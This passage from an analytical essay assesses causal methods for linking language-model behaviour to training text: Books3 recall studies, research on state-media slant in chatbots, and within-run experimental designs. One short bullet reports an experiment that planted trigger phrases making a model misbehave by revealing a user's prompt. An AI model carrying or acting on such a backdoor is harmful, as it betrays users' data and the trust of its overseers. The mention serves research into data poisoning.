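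A book's presence in Books3 also doesn't show that a given model trained on it. The original Llama model trained on the books in The Pile, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed whether they used Books3. Jia and Nagaraj treat the positive estimates as indirect evidence that these companies did. That inference depends on the exclusion restriction even more than the estimate does, because anything else that raised scores for books from the same years would be mistaken for use of Books3.

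### Obscure books and bestsellers

Jia and Nagaraj divided the books into four groups by their number of Goodreads reviews, repeated the analysis in each, and found a larger estimated effect for less popular books. Their explanation is that a model can learn about a popular book from reviews, summaries and quotations, so the full text adds little, whereas an obscure book has few such substitutes. Other research on memorisation supports the point about popular books. *Memorization* (2025) reports that researchers can extract more text from a model when a book is more popular, probably because the training data contains more copies of it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) also found that recent Llama models had memorised some popular books far more heavily than the researchers expected.

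But for books with more than 1,000 reviews, the estimated effect is negative. Taken literally, this means that training on the full text of *The Catcher in the Rye*, which is in Books3, made models worse at recalling it. Jia and Nagaraj call the result puzzling and suggest only that full text may hurt recall.

Old classics could explain this result. The sample includes books from the nineteenth century and earlier, and each of those publication years has a tiny share of Books3. Many of the old books with over 1,000 reviews are probably out of copyright and widely available online in full. In Chang and colleagues' study, GPT-4 got 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* right. It averaged 24% on novels published before 1923 and 3% on later bestsellers. If Jia and Nagaraj's most popular group contains many such classics, the instrument compares recent bestsellers with books that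 models have nearly memorized, and the difference is wrongly attributed to the low Books3 share of the classics' publication years. Neither study tests this explanation, but repeating the analysis without out-of-copyright books would be easy.

If the explanation is right, publication year changes a model's recall by a path other than Books3, which violates the exclusion restriction for more than just the bestsellers. The bias could have a different sign among obscure books, where few classics raise the scores for early years.

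### Other paths from publication year to recall

Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that publication year could affect scores through popularity or quality. When they control for the popularity groups and for each book's reviews and ratings, the estimates barely change, with the effect for GPT-3.5, for example, rising from 2.8 to 3.0 points. With such controls, they see no reason why a particular year, "such as 2018 vs 2022", should matter except through Books3.

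That example doesn't work for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI gives September 2021 as the end of the model's training data. A book from 2022 can't have been in it in any form, including reviews and summaries. Books3 hardly covers that year either. Some of the drop in scores after 2020 therefore reflects the model's cutoff rather than the contents of Books3. The other models have later cutoffs, but people had still had less time to discuss the newest books online. Goodreads counts correct for this only partly, because they include reviews written after a model's training ended.

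The writing also changes over time. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined a set of excerpts that researchers use to test methods for detecting training text. Half came from Books3 books that GPT-3 had memorised and half from books first published in 2023 or later. A simple classifier that counted words, without using any language model, told the two apart with an AUC of 91.4%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The best published method that did use the model reached 88.0%. The classifier still reached 80.3% when no author appeared in both its training and test excerpts.

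*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) found a similar problem with Wikipedia. Tests meant to detect training text also separated articles held out of training from articles written after 2023, so they were detecting when an article was written rather than whether the model had trained on it. Neither study tested name cloze, but if vocabulary and subject matter shift this much over time, the difficulty of guessing a name may shift too.

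Other collections of books in the training data could bias the estimated effect of Books3 in either direction. Jia and Nagaraj obtained every text in their sample from LibGen, so even the books outside Books3 were available in a pirate library. Authors who sued Anthropic alleged that it had used LibGen as well as Books3. A model trained on LibGen would have seen many of the comparison books in full, which would shrink the estimated effect. This could be why Claude, Gemini and the larger Llama model have higher average scores than the GPT models but smaller effects. The estimate could instead be too large if other collections produce the same pattern as Books3 by covering the same years most heavily, as they might if e-book piracy in general peaked then.

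Developers also use different books for different models. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested OpenAI's models on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media. GPT-4o recognised paywalled text with an AUC of 82%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised the freely available samples relatively better. A single instrument based on Books3 can't account for these differences between models' book collections.

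Jia and Nagaraj's table allows a rough test of exclusion, although they don't use it as one. They label the comparison between 2011–2020 and other years as an ordinary regression, or OLS. Its variable is a range of publication years, which makes it a second instrument. An OLS regression would normally use actual inclusion in Books3, and would show how much confounding the instrument removes. If exclusion holds, the gap in scores must equal the effect of inclusion multiplied by the gap in inclusion rates. The gap in inclusion rates can't exceed 100 percentage points, so the effect must be at least as large as the gap in scores.

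For Gemini, this gives a lower limit of 3.3 points on the effect, but the estimate from the yearly shares is 1.1. The lower limit is also more than twice the estimate for Claude and for Llama 70B. For the smaller Llama model, the lower limit is 1.1 points and the estimate is near zero. Jia and Nagaraj describe the two sets of results as consistent in magnitude, which is roughly true only for the GPT models. The effect of inclusion may differ between books from different years, which could explain part of the discrepancy. The simpler explanation is that books from 2011–2020 also score higher for reasons other than inclusion.

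A placebo model would help settle this. A researcher could confirm that a book's text is absent from Olmo 3's public corpus and then run the same test. If Olmo's scores also peak for books from the early 2010s, something other than Books3 produces at least part of the pattern. The smaller Llama model is already a weak placebo. Its estimate near zero suggests that the passages from well-covered years aren't simply easier, but it gets only 4% of names right, so a difference would be hard to detect.

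### One value of the instrument per year

The sample has 12,916 books, but the instrument takes only one value for each publication year. Books from 2013 all share that value, as well as anything else about 2013 that might affect their scores. Jia and Nagaraj use standard errors that allow noise to vary from book to book but treat the books as independent. Standard errors clustered by publication year, which allow books from the same year to resemble one another, would probably be larger.

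*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) argues that whether to cluster should depend on how units were sampled and how the treatment was assigned, and that the data alone can't determine this. *Panel Data with Unknown Clusters* (2021) likewise shows that an estimate has an error component shared within groups when whole groups receive the treatment together. Since every book from a given year gets the same value of the instrument, a researcher should cluster by year.

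The textbook formula that Abadie and colleagues discuss gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. With N units in C groups of equal size, the ordinary variance has to be multiplied by

1 + ρ_ε ρ_W N / C

Here ρ_W is the correlation within groups of the variable of interest, and ρ_ε is the correlation within groups of the unexplained part of the outcome. ρ_W is 1 because the instrument is identical within a year. Suppose the books are spread evenly over 100 years, so that N / C is about 129. If ρ_ε is only 0.01, the standard errors grow by half. The two GPT estimates would then still be clearly different from zero, but those for Claude, Gemini and Llama 70B would not. The Claude and Gemini estimates would stop being clearly different from zero at a ρ_ε of 0.0013, and the GPT-3.5 estimate at about 0.08.

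These correlations are assumptions, and calculating the real ones would require the book-level data. The sample is also concentrated in recent decades, and uneven groups usually make the problem worse. However, even with a correlation of 0.05, the first-stage F-statistic would be about 450, so the instrument is not weak.

Clustering by year may not be enough, since neighbouring years are also alike. The yearly shares start to climb steeply around 2007, peak between 2011 and 2014 and fall after 2018. Any other influence on recall that rose and fell over the same period would give the same results, however many books the sample contains. Controlling for each year separately would remove such influences, but also all variation in the instrument. Controlling for a smooth trend in publication year is a possible compromise, though it would still remove much of the variation.

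### Recall and performance

Matthew Sag (2025), in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects to the study on different grounds. Jia and Nagaraj describe the name test as a measure of a model's performance, but Chang and colleagues had introduced the same test to detect memorisation. Sag argues that recalling a hidden name is close to predicting the next token, so training on the passage has a strong effect on it. It has little to do with summarising, reasoning or following instructions. A better instrument wouldn't fix this, because the study would still be estimating an effect on recall.

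This is a problem of construct validity, and Jia and Nagaraj concede much of it. They call the test narrow, say the link between pirated books and performance is only indirect, and suggest adding tasks such as summarising a book or analysing it critically. They also cite earlier work that connects such tests to general ability, but acknowledge that the connection has not yet been shown in their own setting.

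Chang and colleagues' results mostly support Sag. They gave GPT-4 250-word passages and asked when each book was first published. Its average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of books it had memorised best and 14.5 years for the tenth it had memorised least. But a model that recognises a book can recall its date without reading the passage. Memorisation made no clear difference when they asked how much time passes within the passage, which does require reading it. The correlation with human answers was 0.50 for the best-memorised tenth and 0.27 for the least-memorised, but that gap could be due to chance, and it almost disappeared when they compared fifths instead (0.47 and 0.46).

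The test is even weaker evidence about a model's values, because a model can recall every name in a political memoir without adopting the author's politics. Chang and colleagues suggest that the values in memorised books may influence a model's other behaviour, but they leave this question to future work.

### A version for values

The same approach could work for values with some changes. The outcome would have to be the model's stance on a text's subject rather than its recall of names. A researcher could collect books that each argue for a position on a narrow question, such as whether cities should require new buildings to include parking. The researcher could then score the model's stance on each topic, as in the earlier invented example, using questions that don't mention the book. Asking the base model the same questions would help, because post-training may teach an assistant to avoid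 taking sides on some topics more than on others.

The researcher would also have to know the model's exposure, which rules out most closed models. With an open model and a searchable corpus, the researcher could also count quotations and copies from other sources, but the result may not hold for the most capable closed models.

Publication year would be a poor instrument for stances, even if it were a good one for recall. Opinions change with time, so books from 2013 tend to share positions with articles and forum posts from 2013, which the model also trained on. The instrument should have no connection with the topic. Chance in the hashing or sharding during deduplication would qualify, as would a filter that samples documents at random given their scores. An accident could also work, such as a file-conversion program failing on e-books with a formatting fault, but the researcher would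 have to check that the fault wasn't typical of particular publishers or genres.

Sample size might not be an obstacle. If the stance score, which runs from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.2 across topics, and the instrument raises the chance of inclusion by 50 percentage points in half the sample, a study of 12,916 independent topics would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.02 per book. In practice, many books share a topic, so the sample size would be the smaller number of topics. The effect may also be tiny. An argument about parking appears in thousands of texts, so adding one more may change nothing, whereas a minor character's name may appear in only one book. Jia and Nagaraj's estimates were larger for obscure books, which is a reason to choose topics with little other coverage, although a model's opinions on such topics may reveal little about its values in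 general.

A further difficulty is interference, where training on one text changes the model's answers about others because all texts update the same parameters. Chang and colleagues saw this even in the name test. When GPT-4 guessed wrongly on a new book, it was about four times as likely to give a name associated with books it had memorised as one associated with books it had not. This has a limited effect on a test of recall, since a name borrowed from another book is usually wrong anyway. But a book that argues against parking requirements may also shift the model's views on zoning, rent control and property rights. If those are the comparison topics, the model's answers on them change too, and the difference between the groups understates the effect. A change in the model's general disposition cancels out entirely, as it does in any comparison within one model.

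No known study has tried this design. The closest ones compare whole models. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measures social biases in 25 one-billion-parameter models that differ in their data recipes but share all other training settings. This removes confounding between companies, but each recipe changes many kinds of text at once, so the comparison can't attribute a bias to one of them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) looks for the origin of cognitive biases, such as an excessive preference for guaranteed outcomes, by fine-tuning two open models, OLMo and T5. Their pretraining differs as a whole, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of one kind of text either.

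*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studies reward models, which score possible responses during post-training. Even after training on more than 630,000 human preferences, some reward models built from Gemma and Llama still differed markedly in how they valued agency and communion (roughly, personal achievement and care for others). This is good evidence that a value can survive extensive later training. But different companies made Gemma and Llama, using different corpora and methods, so this result doesn't show which texts, if any, the difference came from.

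## Political slant and state-controlled media: evidence without an instrument

The fullest attempt to trace a disposition of deployed chatbots to a particular body of text doesn't use an instrument. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues argue that governments with control over their country's media have already changed how chatbots answer political questions, because developers train chatbots on the resulting text. They support this with six studies, five of them about China.

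### State text in the training data

Waight and colleagues began with two collections of Chinese news. One has 423,134 newspaper articles that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government. The other has 198,693 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. In the first study, they searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus drawn from Common Crawl, for passages that overlap with these articles.

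They counted a document as a match if its five-word runs had a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with those of a state article (0 means no shared runs, and 1 means the same runs in the same proportions). Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did. By this measure, 1.64% of the Chinese documents match. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ranges from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

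Only about 12% of the matching documents come from known government or news sites, and most share a passage with a state article rather than reprinting it. Official phrasing has evidently spread across the Chinese web. This makes exposure hard to define, because a web page that repeats a slogan counts as state text even if the state had no role in writing the rest.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their corpora, so the second study tested what their models had memorized. Waight and colleagues picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of the state collections, gave each model the first ten words, and counted how often its output closely matched the other ten. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a share as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The state phrases were harder to predict from their openings, so easy guessing doesn't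 explain the result. This is good evidence that the models trained on such text, but it doesn't show how much.

### Adding state text to a small model

The third study was an experiment. Retraining a commercial model without state text was out of reach, so Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained three copies:

- The first copy trained on scripted news.
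- The second trained on other news from state-controlled papers, matched to the scripted articles by broad topic, year and length.
- The third trained on Chinese documents from CulturaX that did not match the state collections.

All three then received the same instruction training, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 Chinese-language questions about China with those of a model that had received only the instruction training.

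After 6,400 examples, or at most 3.3 million tokens, the copy trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two also became more favourable, but by less. When asked "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 examples, the first copy called China a democratic country, while the third called it an autocratic state.

The difference between the copies is more informative than the 80%. All three were trained on Chinese text, so the language alone can't explain why scripted news had the largest effect. But the second copy's news was also state-controlled, so comparing it with the first isolates the effect of scripting, which is only one part of state control over media. Each copy came from a single training run, and the published confidence intervals cover variation between questions, not between runs. Similar results from Llama 3.1 8B make a chance result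 less likely.

A win rate of 80% is also a poor measure of the size of the change, since a slight shift in every answer would give 100%. Waight and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate the answers individually as well, and scripted news again produced the largest increase.

An anonymous referee for *Nature* objected that this setup is nothing like commercial training, where state text is a small part of the Chinese data and is mixed with neutral and critical text. Waight and colleagues replied that the share is large on sensitive subjects and that instruction training came after the state text. But they agreed that nobody outside the companies can reproduce the real conditions, and that text added late in training probably has more influence. The objection is strong on the size of the effect, because scripted news made up all the text added to the first copy, while only 1.64% of Chinese CulturaX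 matches state text. It has less force against the ranking of the three copies, since they all received their Chinese text at the same late stage.

When Waight and colleagues translated the instruction training into Chinese, all three kinds of text had weaker effects. So the language of post-training can change how much of a slant from pretraining appears in the answers. This matters for the remaining studies because they all compare languages.

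### The same question in two languages

Scripted news affected the small model's answers most in Chinese. It had smaller effects in Japanese and Korean, whose writing shares fewer tokens with simplified Chinese, and some effect in English. If commercial models have learned from the same kind of text, they should describe China more favourably in Chinese than in English.

In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that raters could not tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to its subject 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time for other questions. When language models judged answers to a different set of questions, the figure for China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0%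 for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

The fifth study used real questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model's answers were again more favourable to China in Chinese.

Comparing languages within one model removes some confounders, much as comparing topics within one model does. Subtracting the English score from the Chinese one cancels the model's general attitude to China and leaves

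β( S(zh) − S(en) ) + ( V(zh) − V(en) )

where S is the model's exposure to state text in each language, β is the effect of that exposure, and V is everything else that varies with the language. The effects of the model's architecture, its release date and any post-training that affects both languages equally cancel out too.

The second bracket remains. Questions about other countries help with part of it. If GPT-3.5 were simply more polite in Chinese, it would look kinder to every country, and the 52.8% is evidence against that. (The average does hide some variation, because the raters clearly favoured the Chinese answer on some of these questions and the English answer on others.)

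But the control questions can't correct for anything that affects only Chinese-language answers about China. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about their own country without state prompting. Censorship removes criticism, which changes the balance of the corpus even if no model trains on a scripted article. Post-training may also teach a model to handle Chinese politics differently in the two languages. If a model declines to judge a leader in English but answers in Chinese, a rater has to compare a neutral refusal with an opinion. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that separating state influence from the general sentiment of Chinese text is their main task, and comparing languages isn't enough to do it.

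The subtraction also removes any effect that state text has equally on both languages. When DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and GPT-4o answered in the same language, GPT-4o rated DeepSeek-R1's answers as more favourable to China than its own on 99% of the questions. A small gap between a model's Chinese and English answers would therefore be poor evidence that the model has no slant.

### Newer models

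*Nature* took almost a year and a half to review the paper, according to the team's article in the political science publication Good Authority, and the original models were old by the time it appeared. The team therefore repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer ones. For the comparison between languages, described in *Model Audit*, they used a panel of six judges from different developers. In the original, GPT-4o had judged the OpenAI models and Claude Opus the Anthropic ones, so a judge's own slant could have affected the result, although Waight and colleagues had corrected the estimates using human labels and found little difference. The newer models tended to favour China even more when answering in Chinese.

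In a second test, described in *Cross-Model Audit*, they compared nine current models with one another in the same language, as well as comparing each model's Chinese and English answers. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which turns the results of paired contests into scores. If two contestants have scores a and b, the first wins with probability

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

This method scores each model in each language on a common scale, so it can detect a slant that appears in both languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored as the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

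The replication is good evidence that the gap wasn't limited to models from 2024. It adds little evidence about the cause, because comparisons between languages have the same confounders in newer models as in older ones.

### Press freedom as an instrument

The sixth study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Waight and colleagues asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in English and in the national language. Answers in the national language tended to be more favourable, relative to those in English, as press freedom decreased. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed little difference between languages, and answers in the national language were sometimes less favourable. General patriotism alone therefore does not explain the pattern.

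Waight and colleagues present this as a correlation. But press freedom might serve as an instrument, because it comes from outside the AI industry and plausibly changes how much state text is in a model's training data.

The study has no first stage. China is not among the 37 countries, and the study doesn't measure how much state text the training data contains in languages other than Chinese, so the correlation is at best a reduced form.

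Independence also fails, because press freedom in this sample goes along with region, wealth, writing system and probably the amount of text online. All six countries in the freest category are Nordic or Baltic, and all ten in the two least free categories are in Asia, if we count Türkiye. The differences persist when Waight and colleagues account for similar answers within each country, but this doesn't address similarities between neighbouring countries. The effective sample is 37 countries at most.

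Even if governments had set press freedom by lottery, the exclusion restriction would fail, because a government that controls the press also changes what citizens dare to write, which criticism stays online and which subjects appear at all. Suppose a country's web has 1,000 documents about its leader, of which 100 are official, 400 critical and 500 neutral. If censors delete 300 of the critical ones, the official share rises from 10% to 14%, although the amount of official text is unchanged. A model trained on the remaining documents may well describe the leader more favourably because they contain less criticism.

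Another problem is that developers probably do less post-training in Turkmen than in Swedish, and the experiment with translated instructions suggests that this could change the gap. Refusals could change it too. On questions about leaders, the differences between free and unfree countries were much smaller, and the Claude models stayed close to 50%. Waight and colleagues think this reflects Claude's reluctance to discuss political figures. If so, post-training affects the outcome directly, perhaps more in some languages than in others. A Wald ratio would include all of these effects in its estimate of the effect of state text.

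When Waight and colleagues asked the models about the United States instead of the home country, the pattern largely disappeared, so the models aren't simply more flattering in certain languages. Replacing English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. Five other measures of media freedom also gave similar results overall. One tracks how often a government blocks political content online, which is closer to removing criticism. Another tracks how far the media deliver a single political doctrine, which is closer to adding state text. Because the two measures agree, the data can't separate the effect of removing criticism from the effect of adding state text.

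Defining the treatment more broadly, as government control of the media, would avoid part of the difficulty, because censorship and self-censorship would then be part of the effect. This is closer to what Waight and colleagues claim, since they describe coordination and censorship as two parts of the state's power over training data. But the broader claim still requires the independence assumption, and it doesn't trace the slant to any particular text.

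### Combining imperfect studies

Waight and colleagues write that "No single piece of evidence is decisive on its own". They argue that influence through training data best explains all six results together. The strength of this argument depends on whether the rival explanations predict the same results.

If two explanations start out equally likely, and three independent results are each twice as likely under the first, the odds become 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, in its favour. If the rival predicts two of those results equally well, the odds are only 2 to 1. These numbers are invented, but the evidence here has the same problem. If the slant comes mainly from censorship and from what ordinary people write under it, we would still expect to find state phrases in the corpus, more favourable answers in Chinese, and a correlation with press freedom. The fourth, fifth and sixth studies also all compare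 languages, so a flaw in that method would affect all three.

Other results are harder to reconcile with particular rival explanations. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, which we wouldn't expect if the cause were patriotism among Chinese writers. State media that defend friendly governments could produce this difference, but so could unusually hostile English coverage. In the small-model experiment, scripted news had a larger effect than matched news from similar papers, which is direct evidence that the wording of state text can matter.

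In a further test, reported in the paper's supplement, Waight and colleagues asked models when children should receive particular vaccines, using the languages of 59 countries. Where the national schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the correct national answer about 8% of the time for a country that is home to 60% of its language's speakers, and about 17% of the time for one that is home to 98%. Fear of criticising the government is unlikely to explain the age at which a model recommends a vaccine. The result supports the general idea that an institution influences a model more when it dominates the text in a language, though recalling a schedule is not the same as having a political attitude.

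Together, the studies provide strong evidence that commercial models have trained on state-coordinated text and that such text can make a model more favourable to a government. They provide reasonable evidence that media control, broadly defined, contributes to the slant of deployed models. They don't show how much of the gap between Chinese and English answers would disappear if a developer removed only the state text.

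Waight and colleagues accept this limit, noting that none of their experiments can fully substitute for a commercial model trained without the products of state media control. Their collections also capture only some of the state's direct intervention and almost none of its indirect effects, so a developer who removed every matching document would still leave much of the influence in place. They add that companies could close the gap between languages through translation or further fine-tuning, which would remove the visible sign of the influence but not necessarily the influence itself.

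## Comparisons within a single training run

Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain a commercial model without state text, and few researchers could. A cheaper approach is to compare passages within a single training run. The model trains on millions of passages and not on others, and it reaches each training passage at a particular step, so that passage is untreated until then. If the outcome is measured for each passage, such as how well the model predicts it, one run supplies thousands of treated and untreated units.

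The four studies below use this idea in different ways. None of them measures values, so the question is whether their assumptions would still hold in a study that did.

### Before and after training on a text

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period. The outcome is a passage's log-likelihood, which rises as the model gets better at predicting the passage. The paper defines memorisation as how much training on a passage changes its log-likelihood.

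Write Y_c(x; g) for the score of passage x at checkpoint c (a saved version of the model) if training reaches the passage at step g, and Y_c(x; ∞) for its score if training never does. The average effect for passages reached at step g is

τ(g, c) = E[ Y_c(x; g) − Y_c(x; ∞) | G(x) = g ]

where G(x) is the step at which the run actually reached x. Nobody can observe the second term for a passage in the training data. One substitute is the average score of held-out passages, which works if chance alone decided which passages to hold out. But developers sometimes remove duplicates from the training data and not from the held-out data, so the two can differ from the start. Lesci and colleagues therefore subtract each group's earlier score:

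τ̂(g, c) = ( Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g) ) − ( Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞) )

The bars stand for averages, and g−1 is the last checkpoint before training on the passages. In an invented example, a group of passages scores −2.50 per token before the model trains on them and −2.40 after, while held-out passages go from −2.60 to −2.58. The estimate is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. Comparing only the later scores would have given 0.18, but 0.10 of that difference existed before training.

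The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that the treated passages would have improved by the same amount on average as the held-out ones if the model had not trained on them. The second, no anticipation, is that training on a passage has no effect before it happens. Parallel trends could fail if, for example, the treated passages had more near-copies later in the corpus than the held-out passages did. The copies would keep raising the treated passages' scores, and the estimate would attribute the rise to the original passages. Lesci and colleagues reduced this risk by using models trained on deduplicated data.

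Subtracting the earlier score usually makes the estimate more precise too. If each score has variance σ², and a passage's scores before and after have correlation ρ, the average change across n passages has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

compared with σ²/n for the average score itself. The change is less noisy whenever ρ exceeds 0.5, which is likely because passages that are hard to predict tend to stay hard.

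Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They scored about 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised passages more strongly and for longer, and in the smallest model the effect didn't persist. The immediate effect was largest when the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was high. Yet many passages left no detectable trace by the end of the first pass through the data, and the passages seen most recently left the strongest traces. They suggest that large updates overwrite what the model learned before, while the smaller updates near the end leave more of it intact.

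These patterns were similar across model sizes, so results from the 410-million-parameter model predicted those from the 12-billion-parameter model well. This is encouraging for studies on small models, but the results cover only how well a model predicts a passage. A model could lose its ability to predict an essay's wording and still retain the essay's attitude.

### Inside and outside the vocabulary

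Before training, a tokeniser splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. One common method builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging the two adjacent pieces that occur together most often, and stops at a size chosen in advance, such as 32,000. Pieces just inside the cutoff are therefore much like those just outside it. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) used this similarity for a regression discontinuity design. They built a list of 320,000 pieces and cut it short, so they knew which pieces would have come next. If "hello" is on the shortened list, the model receives it as one token. Otherwise it might receive "he" and "llo".

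In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the cut-off and −10.60 for strings just outside. The gap was 2.88 nats, so being a single token made a string 17 to 18 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the gap was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

The estimate was unstable when Lesci and colleagues used fewer than 500 pieces around the cut-off, but stable with at least 1,000 on each side. They got similar results with more flexible curves and with a different method of building the vocabulary. However, they trained every model with the same seed, so these checks don't show how much the gap varies between runs.

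This design has an unusually clean first stage, because the cut-off fully determines whether a piece is in the vocabulary. But the treatment is whether the model receives a string as one token or several, and the string appears in the training text equally often either way. So the study shows that a cut-off can isolate an effect within one run, but it doesn't estimate the effect of exposure to text. The equivalent for exposure would be a filter's cut-off, such as FineWeb-Edu's.

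Lesci and colleagues also had to exclude any piece contained in a longer one. Adding "hello" to the vocabulary changes how often "he" appears as a separate token, so treating one unit affects another. They could identify overlapping pieces by their spelling, but there is no comparable rule for texts that express related values.

### Adjusting for measured confounders

A language model might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago" simply because Chicago often appears near Obama's name. To test for such shortcuts without retraining, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, drew a diagram of what they believed causes what, and used it to decide which confounders to adjust for. The adjustment is

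P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

where Y is the model's prediction, X is the treatment, Z is the confounders, and do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of merely observing it. In words, the researcher compares predictions among cases with the same confounders, then averages over all the values the confounders take.

In the Obama example, the treatment is whether a place is the one that appears most often with Obama's name. The confounder is the number of sentences that contain both the place and the name, sorted into five bands. Elazar and colleagues also matched each name's most frequent partner with its second most frequent. In their corpus, the web browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google, so Google is a close comparison for Apple. They included prompts for which the most frequent partner is probably wrong, such as "Safari was sold to",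 to see whether the model would still name that partner.

The study covered 32 models of an older type that fills in missing words. For one of them, BERT-base, being the most frequent partner raised the chance that the model would choose a word by 18.5 percentage points. A hypothetical model that always answered correctly would show an effect of only 0.2 points, so factual knowledge doesn't explain the result. Across 25 versions of BERT-base trained with different random seeds, the effect averaged 17.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.6, so chance differences between training runs have little influence on it.

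The effect differed greatly between kinds of fact. It was almost zero for people's occupations and about 58 points for products' manufacturers. König and colleagues warn more generally that when a comparison within a run averages over many texts, the average need not hold for any one of them.

Elazar and colleagues call unobserved confounding the "Achilles heel" of such studies, and they left a sensitivity analysis to future work. One possible confounder is a word's overall frequency. A subject's most frequent partner is probably also a common word in general, and the adjustment doesn't hold that constant. Confounding would be a much worse problem for values. An essay's opinions may be related to its popularity, date, tone and intended readers, and to everything else written on the subject, and nobody could measure all of these.

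### Ten experiments in one run

A developer can instead insert the text at random. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments on it at once. The experiments together changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. They did the same with models of three other sizes, the largest of which had 2.7 billion parameters.

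Three of the experiments were new. They inserted documents about invented subjects (including a Martian government), school-level mathematics problems, and random noise that works as a watermark. Five others replicated earlier studies:

- They leaked the answers to test questions, to see how much the model's scores rose.
- They hid unusual strings in ordinary text, to measure how easily the model gives away private data.
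- They removed certain passages, to see whether the model could still complete them word for word.
- They planted trigger phrases that make the model misbehave, for example by revealing a user's prompt.
- They tracked how quickly the model forgot individual batches.

The last two experiments inserted news articles and extra ordinary text, and Bordt and Pawelczyk report no results for them.

All five replications agreed with the original findings. Leaking answers four times each raised the score on those questions by about one percentage point, and leaking them 144 times each raised it by 19. The experiments hardly affected the model's general performance. It answered 55.2% of 10,000 unrelated questions correctly, compared with 55.5% for a model with the same starting weights and otherwise the same data.

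This design only works if the experiments don't affect one another. Let Y_i(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

Y_i({i}) and Y_i({i} ∪ T) have the same distribution

for every experiment i and every set T of the others. In words, adding or removing other experiments must make no difference to the result.

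Checking every combination would take over a thousand full runs. A proposed test that needs less compute is to continue training a partly trained model for 100 steps, with one experiment's data replacing about 1% of the text, and then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. This is repeated for each experiment in turn and for all of them together. To judge whether a change is larger than expected by chance, it is compared with how much the same scores drift over 2,000 steps of ordinary training.

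The test can detect expected dependence, since training on the answers to one science test raised the score on a harder version by 6.2 percentage points. The test found no significant effects of one experiment on another, including in models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. But it couldn't be used on the experiment that removed passages, because the partly trained model had already seen them. It could also miss an interaction that builds up slowly over a whole run, because it lasts only 100 steps.

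Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviours may not be independent. Ten experiments on ten values would be a clear example, because text about honesty, obedience and kindness could each change how a model answers the same question about deceiving its developers.

### Interference

As with the books about parking requirements, training on one text can change a model's answers about others. König and colleagues consider this interference a central threat to comparisons within a run, and note that researchers have discussed it much less than differences between the groups. It follows from how training works. In the simplest kind of training step, a text i with loss L_i changes the parameters by −η∇L_i, where η is the learning rate and ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. The score Y_j on an unrelated question then changes by approximately

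ΔY_j ≈ −η ∇Y_j · ∇L_i

This is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular, and nothing guarantees that they are.

Suppose that at step 1,000 a model trains on a newspaper column about an accountant who admits to a mistake in a client's books. A researcher later asks the model whether a nurse should tell a patient about a wrong dose. The column never mentions medicine, so the researcher counts medicine as an untreated topic. But if the column made the model slightly more inclined to admit mistakes, it also changed the answer about the nurse.

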